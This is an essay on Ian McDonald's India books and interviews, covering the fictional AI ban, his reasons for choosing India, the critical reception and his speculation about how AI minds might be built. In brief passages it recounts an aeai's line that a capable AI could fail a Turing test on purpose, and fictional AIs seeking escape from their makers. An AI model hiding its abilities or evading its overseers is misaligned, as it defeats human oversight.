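# Ian McDonald on artificial intelligence, the Singularity and near-future India

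## Ian McDonald, his two India books and the interviews

Ian McDonald (born 1960) is a British science fiction novelist who lives in Belfast. Two of his books, the novel *River of Gods* (2004) and the story collection *Cyberabad Days* (2009), are set in a near-future India where the law bans the most capable artificial intelligences and a special police force hunts them down. McDonald has talked about this setting in interviews since 2001, focusing mostly on India itself. On one occasion he discussed at some length what an AI's mind might be like. He has said little about regulating AI or about the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee.

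McDonald comes from Manchester. He told Nick Gevers in *Future Remix* (2001) that he has a Scottish father and an Irish mother and moved to Northern Ireland at five. He therefore grew up there during the Troubles, some thirty years of political and sectarian violence. He started writing on the dole after his university, where he was studying psychology, threw him out, according to Pete Crowther's piece *Desolation Road* (1991). In 1982 he sold his first story to *Extro*, a short-lived Belfast magazine, and bought a guitar with the money. His first novel, also called *Desolation Road*, came out in 1988, and books about Ireland and East Africa followed in the 1990s. He has also worked in television. He helped make a Northern Irish version of *Sesame Street*, and was head of development at a production company when Locus profiled him in *Ian McDonald* (2006). The European Science Fiction Society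 named him a Grand Master in 2019 (Tor Publishing Group, *About the Author*).

### The two books

*River of Gods* takes place around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence. By then India has broken up into about a dozen rival states, and the monsoon has failed for three years. Awadh, the state that contains Delhi, is building a dam on the Ganges, and its downstream neighbour Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi, is close to war over the water. Gautham Shenoy, an Indian reviewer, points out in *What'll India look like in 2047?* (2016) that all this would fill a novel by itself, and that McDonald uses it as background.

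The publisher's blurb lists nine main characters: a cop and his wife, a politician, a gangster, a journalist, a dropout, a scientist, a comedian and a soap opera set designer. Aj, a young woman who seems to know things about strangers that she can't know, ties several of the stories together, so some reviewers count her as a tenth. The cop is Mr Nandha, whose job is to destroy illegal AIs. The politician, Shaheen Badoor Khan, advises Bharat's prime minister and is the only Muslim in her government. The dropout, Thomas Lull, is a leading AI theorist who has walked away from his career and is hiding in a village in South India.

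In *Interview with Ian McDonald*, shortly before May 2007, McDonald explained to SFFWorld why the novel has so many viewpoints. He was thinking of the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part of the animal and gets the whole wrong. The novel centers on a conspiracy, and he reasoned that a conspiracy only works if no one person can see all of it. Some of his characters never see the whole. The novelist Paul McAuley writes in *An Introduction to Cyberabad Days* that, in the hidden plot, a community of artificial intelligences is trying to win legitimacy and freedom, either by coming to terms with the humans who made them or by escaping them.

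McDonald pitched the book in 1999 and started writing it in 2003. It came out in Britain in 2004 and in the United States in 2006. It won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel of 2004 and was a finalist for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award.

*Cyberabad Days* collects seven stories from the same future. McDonald said he had research left over and ideas that "demanded space and voices of their own", in remarks quoted in ActuSF's *Une interview de Ian McDonald (anglais)* around the time the collection came out. Two of the stories bear on the AI laws. "The Little Goddess" (2005) follows a girl worshipped as a living goddess until her first period, when she has to find another life and ends up in a Delhi marriage market. In "The Djinn's Wife" (2006), a dancer named Esha marries A. J. Rao, a diplomat who is also an AI. The story won the Hugo for best novelette in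 2007.

### How the law treats aeais

McDonald spells AI as "aeai", roughly the way it sounds, and uses the word for any artificial intelligence in this world. Aeais are everywhere and mostly legal. They run financial markets and play every part in *Town and Country*, the soap opera that all of Bharat watches. They also play the celebrity actors who supposedly play those parts, because the public follows gossip about the actors as keenly as the show. A. J. Rao works as a negotiator and also acts in the soap.

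Each aeai has a number that grades its intelligence. Somewhere between 2.5 and 3, an aeai becomes able to pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. The Generation Three aeais, which drive the novel's plot, are far above that level. In his Strange Horizons review, Mark Teppo puts them at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline and describes each as many nodes acting together, whereas a human has a single point of view.

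The legal limit falls near the point where a machine could be mistaken for a person, but accounts of the books disagree about the exact number:

- The usual figure for *River of Gods* is 2.5, with everything above that banned.
- Vector (2006), the British Science Fiction Association's journal, gives 2.8 in an essay on the two stories, and explains that an aeai at that level is indistinguishable from a human 95% of the time.
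- Shenoy puts the ceiling at Level 3 and says that this is where an aeai can pass the Turing test.

The first two may not conflict, since one describes the novel and the other the law that Awadh adopts in the stories. Shenoy's figure is harder to reconcile with the rest, because if an aeai at 2.8 already passes for human nineteen times out of twenty, a ban that began only above 3 would still allow many convincing imitations of humans. Publishers Weekly gives no figure but says that AIs face destruction if they approach human intelligence, which fits either of the lower figures.

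The limit on AI comes from an American law, the Hamilton Acts, which other countries come under pressure to adopt. SF Encyclopedia's *McDonald, Ian* describes a conservative America "attempting vainly to defend its old prerogatives" by deciding how advanced other countries' AI may be. That is a critic's judgement about the motive, but the basic arrangement is clear enough from the stories, both of which end around the time Awadh signs the Acts. Neither Rao nor the former goddess does anything new to break the law, but the signing turns him from a diplomat into a rogue overnight and makes her a fugitive, because by then she relies on aeais herself.

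Bharat is more relaxed and allows higher-level aeais than the Americans do, as Ten Thousand Books' *#6 River of Gods* (2010) notes. Programmers have moved there with their software, and they do much of their work in "sundarbans", which McDonald named after the mangrove forests of the Ganges delta. *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* (Will, 2007) defines sundarbans as data havens where people breed unlicensed and unlawful aeais. Once Awadh has signed, the Generation Threes also take refuge in Bharat.

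Bharat's rules are relaxed, but it still requires licences for aeais and employs Krishna Cops to deal with unlicensed ones. Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!* explains that a government ministry "excommunicates" rogue AIs. In practice, a Krishna Cop such as Mr Nandha tracks them down and destroys them. He carries a "god gun", which works on both people and machines, and hunts illegal aeais with stronger ones that the state controls, named after the Hindu deities Ganesha, Kali, Indra and Saraswati.

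### Why the plot is weak evidence of his opinions

McDonald may not be taking a position on AI policy here, either to warn about dangerous machines or to protest against persecuting them. A novelist has reasons to invent a ban that have nothing to do with whether he would vote for one, since a ban gives him a hunter, some fugitives and a border worth crossing. McDonald has been open about working this way. In January 2012 he explained why he had found India easier to write about than Brazil: "In conservative society, your characters have much more to work against". He had told Gevers much the same a decade earlier, saying that change brings conflict and conflict brings story.

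Characters' lines need the same caution. In one of the best-known lines in *River of Gods*, an aeai says that an aeai clever enough to pass a Turing test would also be clever enough to fail it on purpose. The speaker is a soap star talking to a journalist, and it has its own reasons for what it tells her.

Critics can also find meanings the author didn't consciously intend. Gevers asked whether *Necroville* (1994), in which a company resurrects the dead and keeps them as indebted labour, was a commentary on industrial relations. "Hadn't thought of this," McDonald replied, but he conceded that the reading might have some merit.

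### The interviews

For his opinions, then, the better evidence is what he has said in his own voice. Six interviews between 2001 and 2019 supply most of it:

- October 2001: Gevers, in the British magazine *Interzone*. The two corresponded by e-mail from March 2000 to June 2001, around the publication of McDonald's Mars novel *Ares Express*. The India novel was still a plan. Its working title was *Cyberabad*, it had eleven main characters and a date of 2049, and McDonald already had a picture of "Mr Nandha the AI assassin" crossing the plains by high-speed train.
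- August 2006: Locus, the American trade magazine of science fiction and fantasy, a few months after *River of Gods* came out in the United States. The published excerpts deal with his start as a writer, the origin of the India novel, Northern Ireland and his next book, *Brasyl*.
- Undated, but shortly before May 2007: SFFWorld, a fan website. McDonald says that *Brasyl* is finished and "due out in May". This is the fullest interview on how he researched and built *River of Gods*.
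- July 2010: Jason Pettus, for the Chicago Center for Literature and Photography. The occasion was *The Dervish House*, McDonald's novel about Istanbul, as Boing Boing's *Ian McDonald's research secrets revealed* (2010) noted on 23 July. Fantasy Hotlist's *New Ian McDonald interview* (2010) reprinted long extracts on India, Turkey and his research habits.
- January 2012: John Joseph Adams and David Barr Kirtley's podcast, posted on 6 January as The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy's *GGG#52* (2012). The occasion was *Planesrunner*, his first book for younger readers. The magazine Adams edits printed the conversation that March as Lightspeed's *Ian McDonald*.
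- 2019: Cory de la Guardia, in *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com*. The page has no date, but McDonald's latest book at the time was *Luna: Moon Rising*, from March 2019, and he speaks of 2020 as still to come. He talks about the developing world and about writing.

McDonald discusses artificial intelligence directly and at any length only in the 2012 podcast. Gevers drew a shorter, angrier passage from him about the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the idea of leaving the body for a machine. In the SFFWorld interview, aeais come up as part of the plot.

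The dates affect how much weight each remark can carry. When McDonald attacked Minsky he had not yet started writing the India novel, so the attack shows what he thought before he began. In the podcast, eight years after publication, he was recalling what he had been reading and thinking when he planned the book, and authors' memories of that kind tend to get neater with retelling. He also told Gevers that he couldn't remember writing *Necroville* at all. But he raised AI himself in the podcast. The hosts had asked which science fictional themes he had brought to the countries he wrote about, and for India he named AI.

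## Why he set the story in India

McDonald chose India first and saw its connection with AI later. In the 2012 podcast, as printed in Lightspeed, he interrupted his explanation of how a machine's mind might resemble the Hindu pantheon to say "I'd been thinking about India for quite some time". He noticed the resemblance only as he got further into AI. His earlier interviews fit this order. The plan he described to Gevers already included an AI assassin, but he didn't mention Hindu gods, and he didn't mention AI when describing how the book began in 1999.

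Critics tend to start with how well India suits the story. Teppo, in his Strange Horizons review, finds it a good setting for a story about gods and machines because it readily accepts supernatural beings and has a growing place in the information age. That may be a good reason to set such a story there, but it wasn't McDonald's original reason. A reader whose review is excerpted in Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* (2016) is more suspicious, and takes McDonald's later novels set in Brazil and Turkey as a sign that the Indian setting is "more of a gimmick and a technique" than something the story needed. The reader has a point, since McDonald chose the country before he had much of a story. But he also had several reasons for choosing it, and he gave different ones to different interviewers.

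### The lunch in 1999

McDonald told Locus in August 2006 that the idea came up over lunch and a lot of wine with his agent, John Parker, and his editor, John Jarrold. They were talking about *Kim*, Rudyard Kipling's 1901 novel about an Irish soldier's orphan who grows up on the streets of Lahore and becomes a British spy. McDonald asked why nobody had written a science fiction equivalent, and Jarrold replied that it was McDonald's job to do it, then. McDonald gave SFFWorld the same account in an interview whose web address dates it to November 2006.

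McDonald knew that Kipling was an awkward model. He told Locus that the attitudes of Kipling's time are alien to us, but that he thought Kipling had honestly tried to understand Indian society as he found it.

In the 2012 podcast, McDonald said they were drinking champagne rather than wine, and he didn't mention Kipling. In this version, he and Jarrold were discussing *A Suitable Boy*, *The God of Small Things* and *Midnight's Children*, all by novelists from Indian families, when it occurred to them that India had no big science fiction novel to put beside them. The two versions don't contradict each other, since they could have discussed all four books at the same lunch. The *Kim* version is better evidence, though, because he gave it twice and several years earlier. It's also less flattering, because a British writer who wants to follow Kipling invites an obvious objection. McDonald may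 have heard that objection for some years and come to remember the Indian novels better.

He gave a third explanation in 2010, when he told Pettus that the idea "was born out of an observation" that you never see an Indian on *Star Trek* (Fantasy Hotlist reprinted the exchange). He had made the same point in both 2006 interviews, but only as an example of how science fiction had overlooked India. He said that Americans think of China and Japan when they think of Asia, while people in Britain think of India and its neighbours.

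The example isn't quite right, because Khan, the best-known villain in *Star Trek*, is a Sikh from northern India, although a Mexican actor played him. McDonald knew the character. He told Gevers that he took the unstoppable wave of alien life in his Africa novel *Chaga* (1995) from the film *The Wrath of Khan*.

His broader claim to SFFWorld, that "India had never featured in SF", is also too strong. Amitav Ghosh's *The Calcutta Chromosome* won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, Britain's main prize for science fiction novels, in 1997, two years before the lunch. India also had its own science fiction. Nilanjana Roy, in *From Dune to Cyberabad* (2009), a column for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, traces it back to the 1850s, especially in Bengal and Maharashtra. One of her examples is a story by Premendra Mitra in which monstrous ants overrun the cities of Peru, Venezuela and Ecuador.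 She writes that by setting novels in Brazil and India, McDonald was "returning a very old compliment". His claim that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried a science fiction novel about India on this scale is easier to defend.

McDonald has said openly that fashion and money played a part. British Asian culture was fashionable in 1999, the year the tabla player and producer Talvin Singh won the Mercury Prize for best album, and McDonald thought a science fiction writer should ask what could be done with that. In the podcast he called India "a gap in the market, which I fully exploited".

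### Call centres and the soap opera

India was also in the news for its software. McDonald told Locus that he had been saving web pages about Bangalore and the Western companies that were sending their work there. The call centres delighted him most. Their staff got British names and watched old episodes of the British soaps *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with customers on hold. "That is wonderful," he remembered thinking. "That's where the future is going." He had also come across the industry in his own work, through an Australian company that wanted to film *Desolation Road* for television and had a partner in Bangalore lined up to do the computer graphics.

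McDonald joked to SFFWorld that he had decided to "outsource cyberpunk". Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction, mostly from the 1980s, that combines advanced computing with street crime and poverty, and McDonald felt it had become weak. He called the new book "Khyberpunk", after the Khyber Pass, which is in Pakistan, not India.

Those call centres may have inspired *Town and Country*, the novel's AI soap opera, though McDonald didn't connect the two when he talked about either. Workers in Bangalore learn from a soap how to play a British person, while in the novel software plays both the characters in an Indian soap and the actors who play them. The soap clearly mattered to McDonald. When SFFWorld asked for a taste of the novel, he mentioned it first and said that it was as much a character as any of the humans.

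In the plot this is literally true. The Vector essay explains that the show and its cast turn out to be parts of one superintelligent aeai, which uses them to study how people turn their lives into stories. That gives "The Djinn's Wife" a second meaning. Esha and her aeai husband meet, court, have the wedding of the season and break up, much as a soap couple would, and the essay leaves open how much of this someone has arranged.

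McDonald also drew on Indian popular drama for his storytelling. In remarks quoted by ActuSF, he described *Cyberabad Days* as "fairy tales of New Delhi" and said he wanted the feel of Mumbai cinema, with its open sentiment, big acting and lack of any attempt at realism. He called realism the "most pernicious of Western values". His aim of writing melodrama is relevant to later complaints about clichés, at least for the stories.

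### Belfast and the developing world

McDonald's most consistent reason is that the West has no special claim on the future. He told Gevers that the future was coming to Kenya as much as to Kentucky, and was more interesting in Nairobi than in Nashville. He told SFFWorld that it comes to Kolkata as surely as to Kansas. In 2019 he told de la Guardia that "The future happens everywhere at once" and that the interesting part was what each society did with it. The idea predates the India book, since *Chaga* had already brought the future to East Africa.

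He went further with Gevers, saying there was "more dynamic for change" in Third World societies than in the West. That would explain why a novelist who looks for conflict would prefer India to England. By 2019 he had moved away from this view and called "developing" a "fractal term", meaning that every country has developing and under-developed countries inside it. He attributed the differences more to class than to geography. The later view is probably fairer, but it's a weaker reason for choosing India, because a writer looking for upheaval could also find it in his own country.

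McDonald had told Gevers that he used the phrase "Third World" only if it included Northern Ireland. He cited two communities that history had set against each other, an economy propped up by the public sector, poor infrastructure, a population that could arm itself heavily if nobody listened to it, and a British withdrawal that had stopped halfway. He has repeated the comparison in nearly every interview since. In Locus he called Northern Ireland "England's last colony". In the podcast he said that a few people had questioned him about the comparison and that he firmly stood by it.

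Unionists, who regard Northern Ireland as an ordinary part of the United Kingdom, would certainly question the word "colony", but the parallel with India doesn't depend on it. Britain partitioned both places along religious lines, Ireland in 1921 and India in 1947, and both partitions led to killing. In *River of Gods*, India has divided again, and a Muslim adviser serves in a Hindu government whose enemies are a Hindu fundamentalist party. That subject would understandably appeal to someone from Belfast.

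He also thought that Belfast had trained him to observe. He told SFFWorld that there are thousands of ways to tell a stranger's religion in Northern Ireland and that your life could once depend on it, so he grew up alert to unstated rules. When Pettus asked about the link, he described a nation's divisions as a "hidden narrative" that a visitor has to be very subtle to pick up. He admitted in the same answer that thirty years of violence "does tend to predispose you" to look for such situations elsewhere. That predisposition may also lead an observer to overestimate them.

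His remaining reason was that India suited the kind of novel he wanted to write. He called it "the place for the great social novel". He said in the podcast that a "big fat social novel" suits science fiction because it can follow a technological change through a whole society. A lot of science fiction explores one new idea through a few people close to it, but he wanted to see what AI did to a prime minister's office, a gangster's debts and a bored wife's evenings.

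### How he researched it

McDonald began his research in 1999, four years before he started writing. He had told Gevers that he would deliver the book in June 2002, though he still had a lot of work to do before he could begin, and he missed that date. Before writing, he travelled to India, and was there in March 2003 when India played Australia in the cricket World Cup final. He visited the usual tourist places, then spent three days sailing down the Ganges to Varanasi, camping on sandbars. He went on to Nepal as an afterthought, and that visit led to "The Little Goddess".

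So McDonald had worked out much of the novel before this trip. In 2001 he listed its key images for Gevers, including a rooftop farm, a garland of orange flowers floating on a river and a dog beaten to death for defending a guava tree. Roy says he travelled extensively in India over a period of years, but McDonald has described only the one journey for the novel.

McDonald told SFFWorld that ninety per cent of research never gets used. He compared the rest to yeast, because a small amount of true detail makes a reader believe the whole. He told Pettus that when he researches a place he cooks the food, follows the sports teams, learns a bit of the language, studies the religion and the etiquette, looks at what petrol stations sell, gets drunk on the local alcohol and takes thousands of photographs of boring everyday things. "Of course I get it wrong," he added, and said he could get his own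 street wrong too.

He plans just as heavily. Before he starts a book, he has a detailed outline, up to three hundred pages of notes and about a dozen pages on each character. Shaheen Badoor Khan, the Muslim adviser, still developed beyond the plot planned for him, and McDonald came to respect the character.

McDonald used many viewpoints partly from the same wish to portray a whole country. Besides citing the parable of the blind men and the elephant, he argued that a single narrator would have had to explain everything, or else the world would have looked flat. He went back to John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which depicts an overcrowded Earth and is full of invented news and advertising, because as a teenager he had found it one of the first futures that felt lived in. He adopted Brunner's breadth but achieved it through characters instead of documents.

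### An outsider writing about India

One objection is that McDonald had no business writing the book, and another is that he got India wrong. He had made a similar complaint himself, about Ireland. He told Gevers that he wrote *King of Morning, Queen of Day* (1991) after reading *The Book of Kells*, a fantasy by the American R. A. MacAvoy, whose "American Oirishness" had annoyed him. In the same interview he acknowledged that with India he was in MacAvoy's position. He called himself "the outsider", still working out complicated cultures that weren't his own, and said that it served him right. His complaint about MacAvoy's book was that it hadn't made much effort to get into the complexities of modern Ireland, so by his standard an outsider may write about another country if he makes that effort.

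Many Indian reviewers thought McDonald had portrayed India well. Shenoy wrote, "speaking as an Indian", that he had done his research into the culture, its underbelly and its philosophies. Pradeep Sebastian, in *The Hindu*, had passed the novel over several times as "one more lightweight take on India by a foreigner", but decided it was the most richly imaginative thriller about the country. *India's National Newspaper on the River*, the blog post that quotes him, says McDonald had e-mailed to point out the review, so it wasn't chosen at random. Roy noted that he wrote "fields of dhal", which is roughly "fields of lentil soup", and suggested "fields of masoor", but she called such errors minor and found his future India "incredibly recognisable".

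A less forgiving review, Outlook India's *Cyberabad Days*, praised the collection but listed auto-rickshaws, slums, hijras (South Asia's traditional third gender) and arranged marriages as clichés, and said that McDonald wasn't "particularly bothered about getting his details correct". The last criticism seems unfair, because he photographs details as ordinary as petrol stations, though he may still get some wrong.

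The most detailed criticism is from an Indian reader writing in Kriti's Book Log in February 2012, who thought *River of Gods* was great science fiction in a setting that was "off-kilter". The reader objected that caste, which was already fading from everyday talk, still ruled Bharat in 2047, and that India wouldn't break up the way it does in the novel. The reader found the names, slang and behaviour almost right, which made the mistakes stand out more, and was also disturbed by an India where people hate Muslims and a Hindu fundamentalist party is a serious threat.

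McDonald has the stronger case on that last point. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which grew out of the Hindu nationalist movement, led the national government while he was researching the novel, and in 2014 it won a majority on its own. The complaint about names and slang is harder to dismiss, because an Indian reader is more likely than a visitor to notice such mistakes.

Readers also disagree about his Hindi:

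- Kriti's Book Log objects that he uses Hindi for perfectly ordinary words, such as "alley".
- Open's *Techno Tradition*, a favourable review in an Indian magazine, likes the fact that he "makes no concessions for the Western reader" and leaves words like *jharokha* (an overhanging balcony) unexplained.
- Vector complains about the "patronising italics" that mark Indian words in the first two stories. Both narrators are natives of the region, so the words wouldn't be foreign to them.

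The italics are the easiest of these to fix and may not even have been his decision, since magazines often have a house style for foreign words. A commenter under the Vector essay defended them because without italics it can be hard to tell a foreign word from a misprint. The Hindi itself is more of a problem. Around 2013, a Strange Horizons panel of Indian writers and critics was asked about authors who write "punkah" instead of "fan" to create an exotic atmosphere for Western readers. McDonald wasn't named in the question, but his use of a Hindi word for "alley" has much the same effect.

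Dan Hartland, reviewing *Cyberabad Days* for Strange Horizons, asked who the book was for. He compared McDonald with Vandana Singh, who grew up in New Delhi and reworks Indian myth for both Indian and Western readers. He called McDonald's novels "about, but not of, India", meaning that they are Western science fiction, written for a largely Western audience, that uses the country for its own ends. He still thought the book excellent because, in his view, McDonald knows he is a guest. In the story "Kyle Meets the River", for example, an American consultant's son realises how little of the place connects with his own life.

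Suparno Banerjee is more favourable still in *Crossing the Border* (*Science Fiction Studies*, 2016). Banerjee argues that the two books depart from the Orientalism of most Western science fiction, which treats the East as exotic and inferior, and that McDonald's empathy suits writing across cultures despite the books' flaws. Banerjee also warns against relying too much on "native informants". The reviews support this warning, since Shenoy and the reader at Kriti's Book Log both judged the novel from their own knowledge of India and reached opposite conclusions about the setting.

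McDonald's usual answer is that Indians liked it. He told SFFWorld that the general opinion was "not bad for a firangi", a foreigner. In the podcast he gave it as "Not bad for a gora", a white man, and said that any grumbles usually came from Westerners. The phrase probably goes back to the *Times of India*, which had called the novel "Not bad for a firang who has oodles of imagination and chutzpah". Good reviews are a fair reply to the charge that the book's India is fake, but they don't answer the complaint that a Westerner is profiting from somebody else's culture, which could be true even of a perfectly accurate book.

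He answered that second complaint by pointing to Northern Ireland. He described to SFFWorld an online argument in which people who hadn't read the book asked who this Westerner thought he was. He said he could point out that "I'm the one living in the British Empire's last colony, not you", but it wouldn't fit the script. This is his weakest answer. Living in Belfast may give him sympathy with colonised people, but he isn't Indian, and he had a British publisher and readers for whom India was a novelty. He also used his ties to Britain's colonial history when it suited him. Asked in the same interview why he had picked India, he said that "our side of the Atlantic" had a closer "historical and colonial relationship" with South Asia, which puts him on the side of the colonisers. He did concede that the argument had made him think about what he wrote.

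He took more seriously the worry that he might be crowding out Indian writers. The producer who bought the film rights had hinted that McDonald had "so extensively settled the terrain" that nobody else would tackle it for a long time. McDonald said he wouldn't want to discourage Indian writers, and that "It's a big country". Roy reports that he thought the shift towards the developing world should have come from writers who live there. She hoped his success would help Indian writers, because explicitly Indian science fiction was hard to sell abroad. She thought it would take several writers like McDonald to change foreign publishers' minds.

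There is a little evidence that the book did help. On the Strange Horizons panel, Swapna Kishore, a science fiction writer who lives in India, named *River of Gods* among the books that had shown her what fiction could be like, alongside *The Calcutta Chromosome* and the stories of Satyajit Ray. But Indrapramit Das classed it as a British novel set in India, and Shweta Narayan did not want the label "Indian" applied to writers who stand in a coloniser's relation to the subcontinent.

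## What kind of mind an AI would have

McDonald talks about AI minds at length only in his answer to the podcast hosts' question about themes. He said he had been reading quite a bit about AI and wasn't convinced by the usual picture of it, in which an AI is "a little homunculus, a little miniature human being", a brain in a box that thinks the way people think and about the same things. In the answer as Lightspeed printed it, he argues that an AI's mind needn't resemble ours and guesses how a very large one might be put together.

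### The argument from environment

He gave the argument quickly, without setting it out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence evolved in response to a fairly specific set of physical and social conditions.
2. Software faces other conditions. It has no body. It moves only when somebody carries the laptop it runs on, or when it copies itself to another machine, and it can make endless copies. A human mind is "trapped in one place for one time", and its information degrades.
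3. So we have no reason to assume that an AI would think as we do.

McDonald put the first step more strongly, saying that "everything that makes us human is a response to the environment we live in". That's probably an overstatement, since some human traits are accidents or side effects of others, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Much human thought is about food, illness, children and what the neighbours think, and a program has no need to think about any of these.

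The inference is shakier, because different conditions can produce similar results. Octopuses and humans have been evolving separately for over 500 million years, yet both have eyes like cameras, since there are only so many good ways to form an image. There may also be only so many good ways to plan a route or prove a theorem, in which case McDonald could be right about what an AI would want and wrong about much of how it would reason. The people who build AI also put some pressure on software to become more like us, because they want products that understand customers.

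He had told Gevers something similar in 2001. While attacking Marvin Minsky's hopes of leaving the body, he said that "evolution works, in any environment" and concluded that machines would have to become more like biological systems. This need not contradict his later view, since wasps and mushrooms are biological and neither thinks like a person.

McDonald also said that a disembodied brain in a box would be a copy of an intelligence, not "an intelligence in its own right". He didn't explain the distinction, but it's probably about where a mind's traits come from. Panic at a threat to life is useful to a person, who has only one body. If a program with a backup from that morning panics when someone threatens to switch it off, it does so only because its engineers modelled it on people. An intelligence in its own right would have reactions that suited its own situation. It might stay calm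 about being switched off but worry a great deal about someone tampering with the backup.

On this reading, a copy could be as clever as the original. The distinction between them is also unclear, because people have traits that no longer suit their surroundings, such as a craving for sugar, yet nobody would call us copies of our ancestors' intelligence.

### One program, a thousand copies

McDonald mentioned copying only briefly, but the ability to be copied may be the biggest difference between software and people. Suppose a program has to find a forged deed in the land records of a thousand villages. At noon its operator starts a thousand identical copies, all with the same memories, and gives each one village. At five the operator merges what they found into the memory of one program and deletes the copies.

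At noon it's natural to say that one program is running in a thousand places. By five the copies have read different things, and copy 412, which found the deed, may have reached conclusions the others would reject. The individual could be the program itself, each running copy, or the whole operation, with the copies as something like its hands.

The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what a chatbot's user is talking to, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness from Google DeepMind and several universities. His candidates are the model, the hardware running it, the "thread" of a single conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. He prefers the virtual instance when one model produces all the replies, and the thread when several models take turns replying. By that standard, each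 of the thousand copies would probably count as a separate individual from noon to five, because each has its own memory and task.

The answer decides what counts as a death:

- If the individual is the program, nobody dies at five. The program dies when somebody erases the last copy and the last backup.
- If each running copy is an individual, a thousand of them die at five, even though their discoveries survive.
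- If the individual is the whole operation, a copy that crashes at three o'clock is an injury, and the operator can repair it by starting again from the noon version.

It also matters how much the merger keeps. If the operator saves only the location of the deed, almost everything the copies learned that afternoon is lost. If the merged program remembers the afternoon as each of the thousand copies experienced it, it's hard to say what has died. One of the aeais in *River of Gods* would presumably accept the second case calmly. In a scene that Teppo highlights in Strange Horizons, it tells the journalist Najia Askarzadah, "I am made of memory," and asks how she is any different.

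The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that in cases like these, strict identity matters much less than how much of a mind's psychology continues. He compared one such case to taking a real sleeping pill that wipes out the memory of the half hour before sleep. Nobody thinks the person who was awake for that half hour has died. A copy deleted at five has run separately from the surviving program for only five hours, so for Parfit its end would be closer to losing the memory of an afternoon than to dying. That seems right for a five-hour copy, but much less so for one that has run separately for ten years.

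Human cases are easier because a person has one body, which is nearly always enough to tell who is who, even when its matter changes. McDonald told de la Guardia that he could no longer find the voice of *Desolation Road*, and that "Not one atom of the Ian that wrote that book remains". He was exaggerating, but even if that were literally true, he would still be the author, because a single continuous life connects the two Ians. The program's history splits at noon and rejoins at five, which no human life has ever done.

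McDonald had already imagined people who escape this limit. In his story "The Days of Solomon Gursky" (1998), as he described it to Gevers, far-future humans are effectively colonies of tiny machines. They can die and be rebuilt any number of times, so they can cross space at less than the speed of light. He thought we would find such a world almost incomprehensible. That fits his argument about environment, which should also apply to humans once their constraints change.

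### Small gods and bigger gods

His second idea, modelled on the Hindu pantheon, is that a huge AI might consist of thousands of smaller ones, none of them "totally conscious that they were part of a bigger consciousness". The pantheon has "small gods that build up into bigger gods", up to the Trimurti of Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva. Unlike the thousand copies, the smaller AIs could all be different. One might run a bank's trading desk and another a soap opera.

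Taken literally, this means the whole AI is conscious, and the word "totally" suggests that its parts have some awareness too. McDonald didn't argue for either claim. He didn't say what makes anything conscious, or whether the large AI would notice its parts any more than a person notices their neurons.

He also used "conscious" in two ways. Being conscious *that* you are part of something means having that information available to use, which philosophers call access consciousness. They distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it feels like to be you. An AI could lack information about the system it belongs to whether or not it or the system feels anything. So McDonald could be right about what a giant AI and its parts know, and we still wouldn't know whether they feel anything.

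The closest parallel in AI research is Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as made up of many "agents", each too simple to have a mind of its own. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to agents that only grasp or move. Builder seems from the outside to know how to make a tower, but all it does is turn other agents on and off.

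Minsky's theory explains more than McDonald's picture because it tries to show how intelligence arises from parts that have none. McDonald's small AIs are already intelligent, so he still has to explain where their intelligence comes from. A bigger problem for him is that Minsky was mainly describing human minds. If Minsky was right, human minds are also made of thousands of parts unaware of the whole, so the pantheon gives no reason to think an AI's mind would differ from ours. McDonald was pleased to have found "a nice non-Western model", but Minsky, an American, had published a similar one a quarter of a century earlier. McDonald didn't mention Minsky's book in the podcast and may not have read it.

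In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether a group can be conscious when its members are too, a question Minsky's agents don't raise. He imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths but have millions of insects in their heads where we have neurons. Each insect is dim and has its own small nervous system, but together they produce an animal that can hold a conversation. Most people who think consciousness depends only on physical organisation would accept that the animal is conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States also has many parts that exchange huge amounts of information, keeps track of its own condition and reacts to threats. It's hard to find a principled reason to call the alien conscious but not the country.

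McDonald's giant AI would be a better candidate for consciousness than the United States, since its parts could exchange information much faster. But some philosophers and scientists deny that a conscious mind can have other conscious minds as parts. Hilary Putnam ruled this out in 1967, to stop his own theory from attributing pain to swarms of bees. Ned Block replied that if tiny intelligent creatures took over the work of the particles in your body, and your brain carried on as before, you surely wouldn't stop being conscious. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also rules it out, because it holds that where conscious systems would overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. If that's correct, McDonald's thousands of small AIs and the big one they form couldn't all be conscious. The dispute is still open, and McDonald's picture requires that conscious minds can be parts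 of a larger one.

### What Hindu texts say about the gods

Some old and important texts do support parts of the picture. In the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, a questioner asks the sage Yajnavalkya how many gods there are. He first gives a number above three thousand, then, when pressed, reduces it to thirty-three, six, three, two, one and a half, and finally one. He explains that the thousands are only the powers of the thirty-three.

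In the *Kena Upanishad*, even the gods don't know what they belong to. They win a battle and take the credit, unaware that they owe the victory to Brahman, the ultimate reality. When Brahman appears before them, they don't recognise it, and the god of fire finds he can't burn a blade of grass.

The *Devi Mahatmya* also describes a greater god assembled from lesser ones. The gods are losing a war against a buffalo demon, so their energies combine to form a goddess who can kill it. Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva contribute too, so in this story the Trimurti is part of the greater god.

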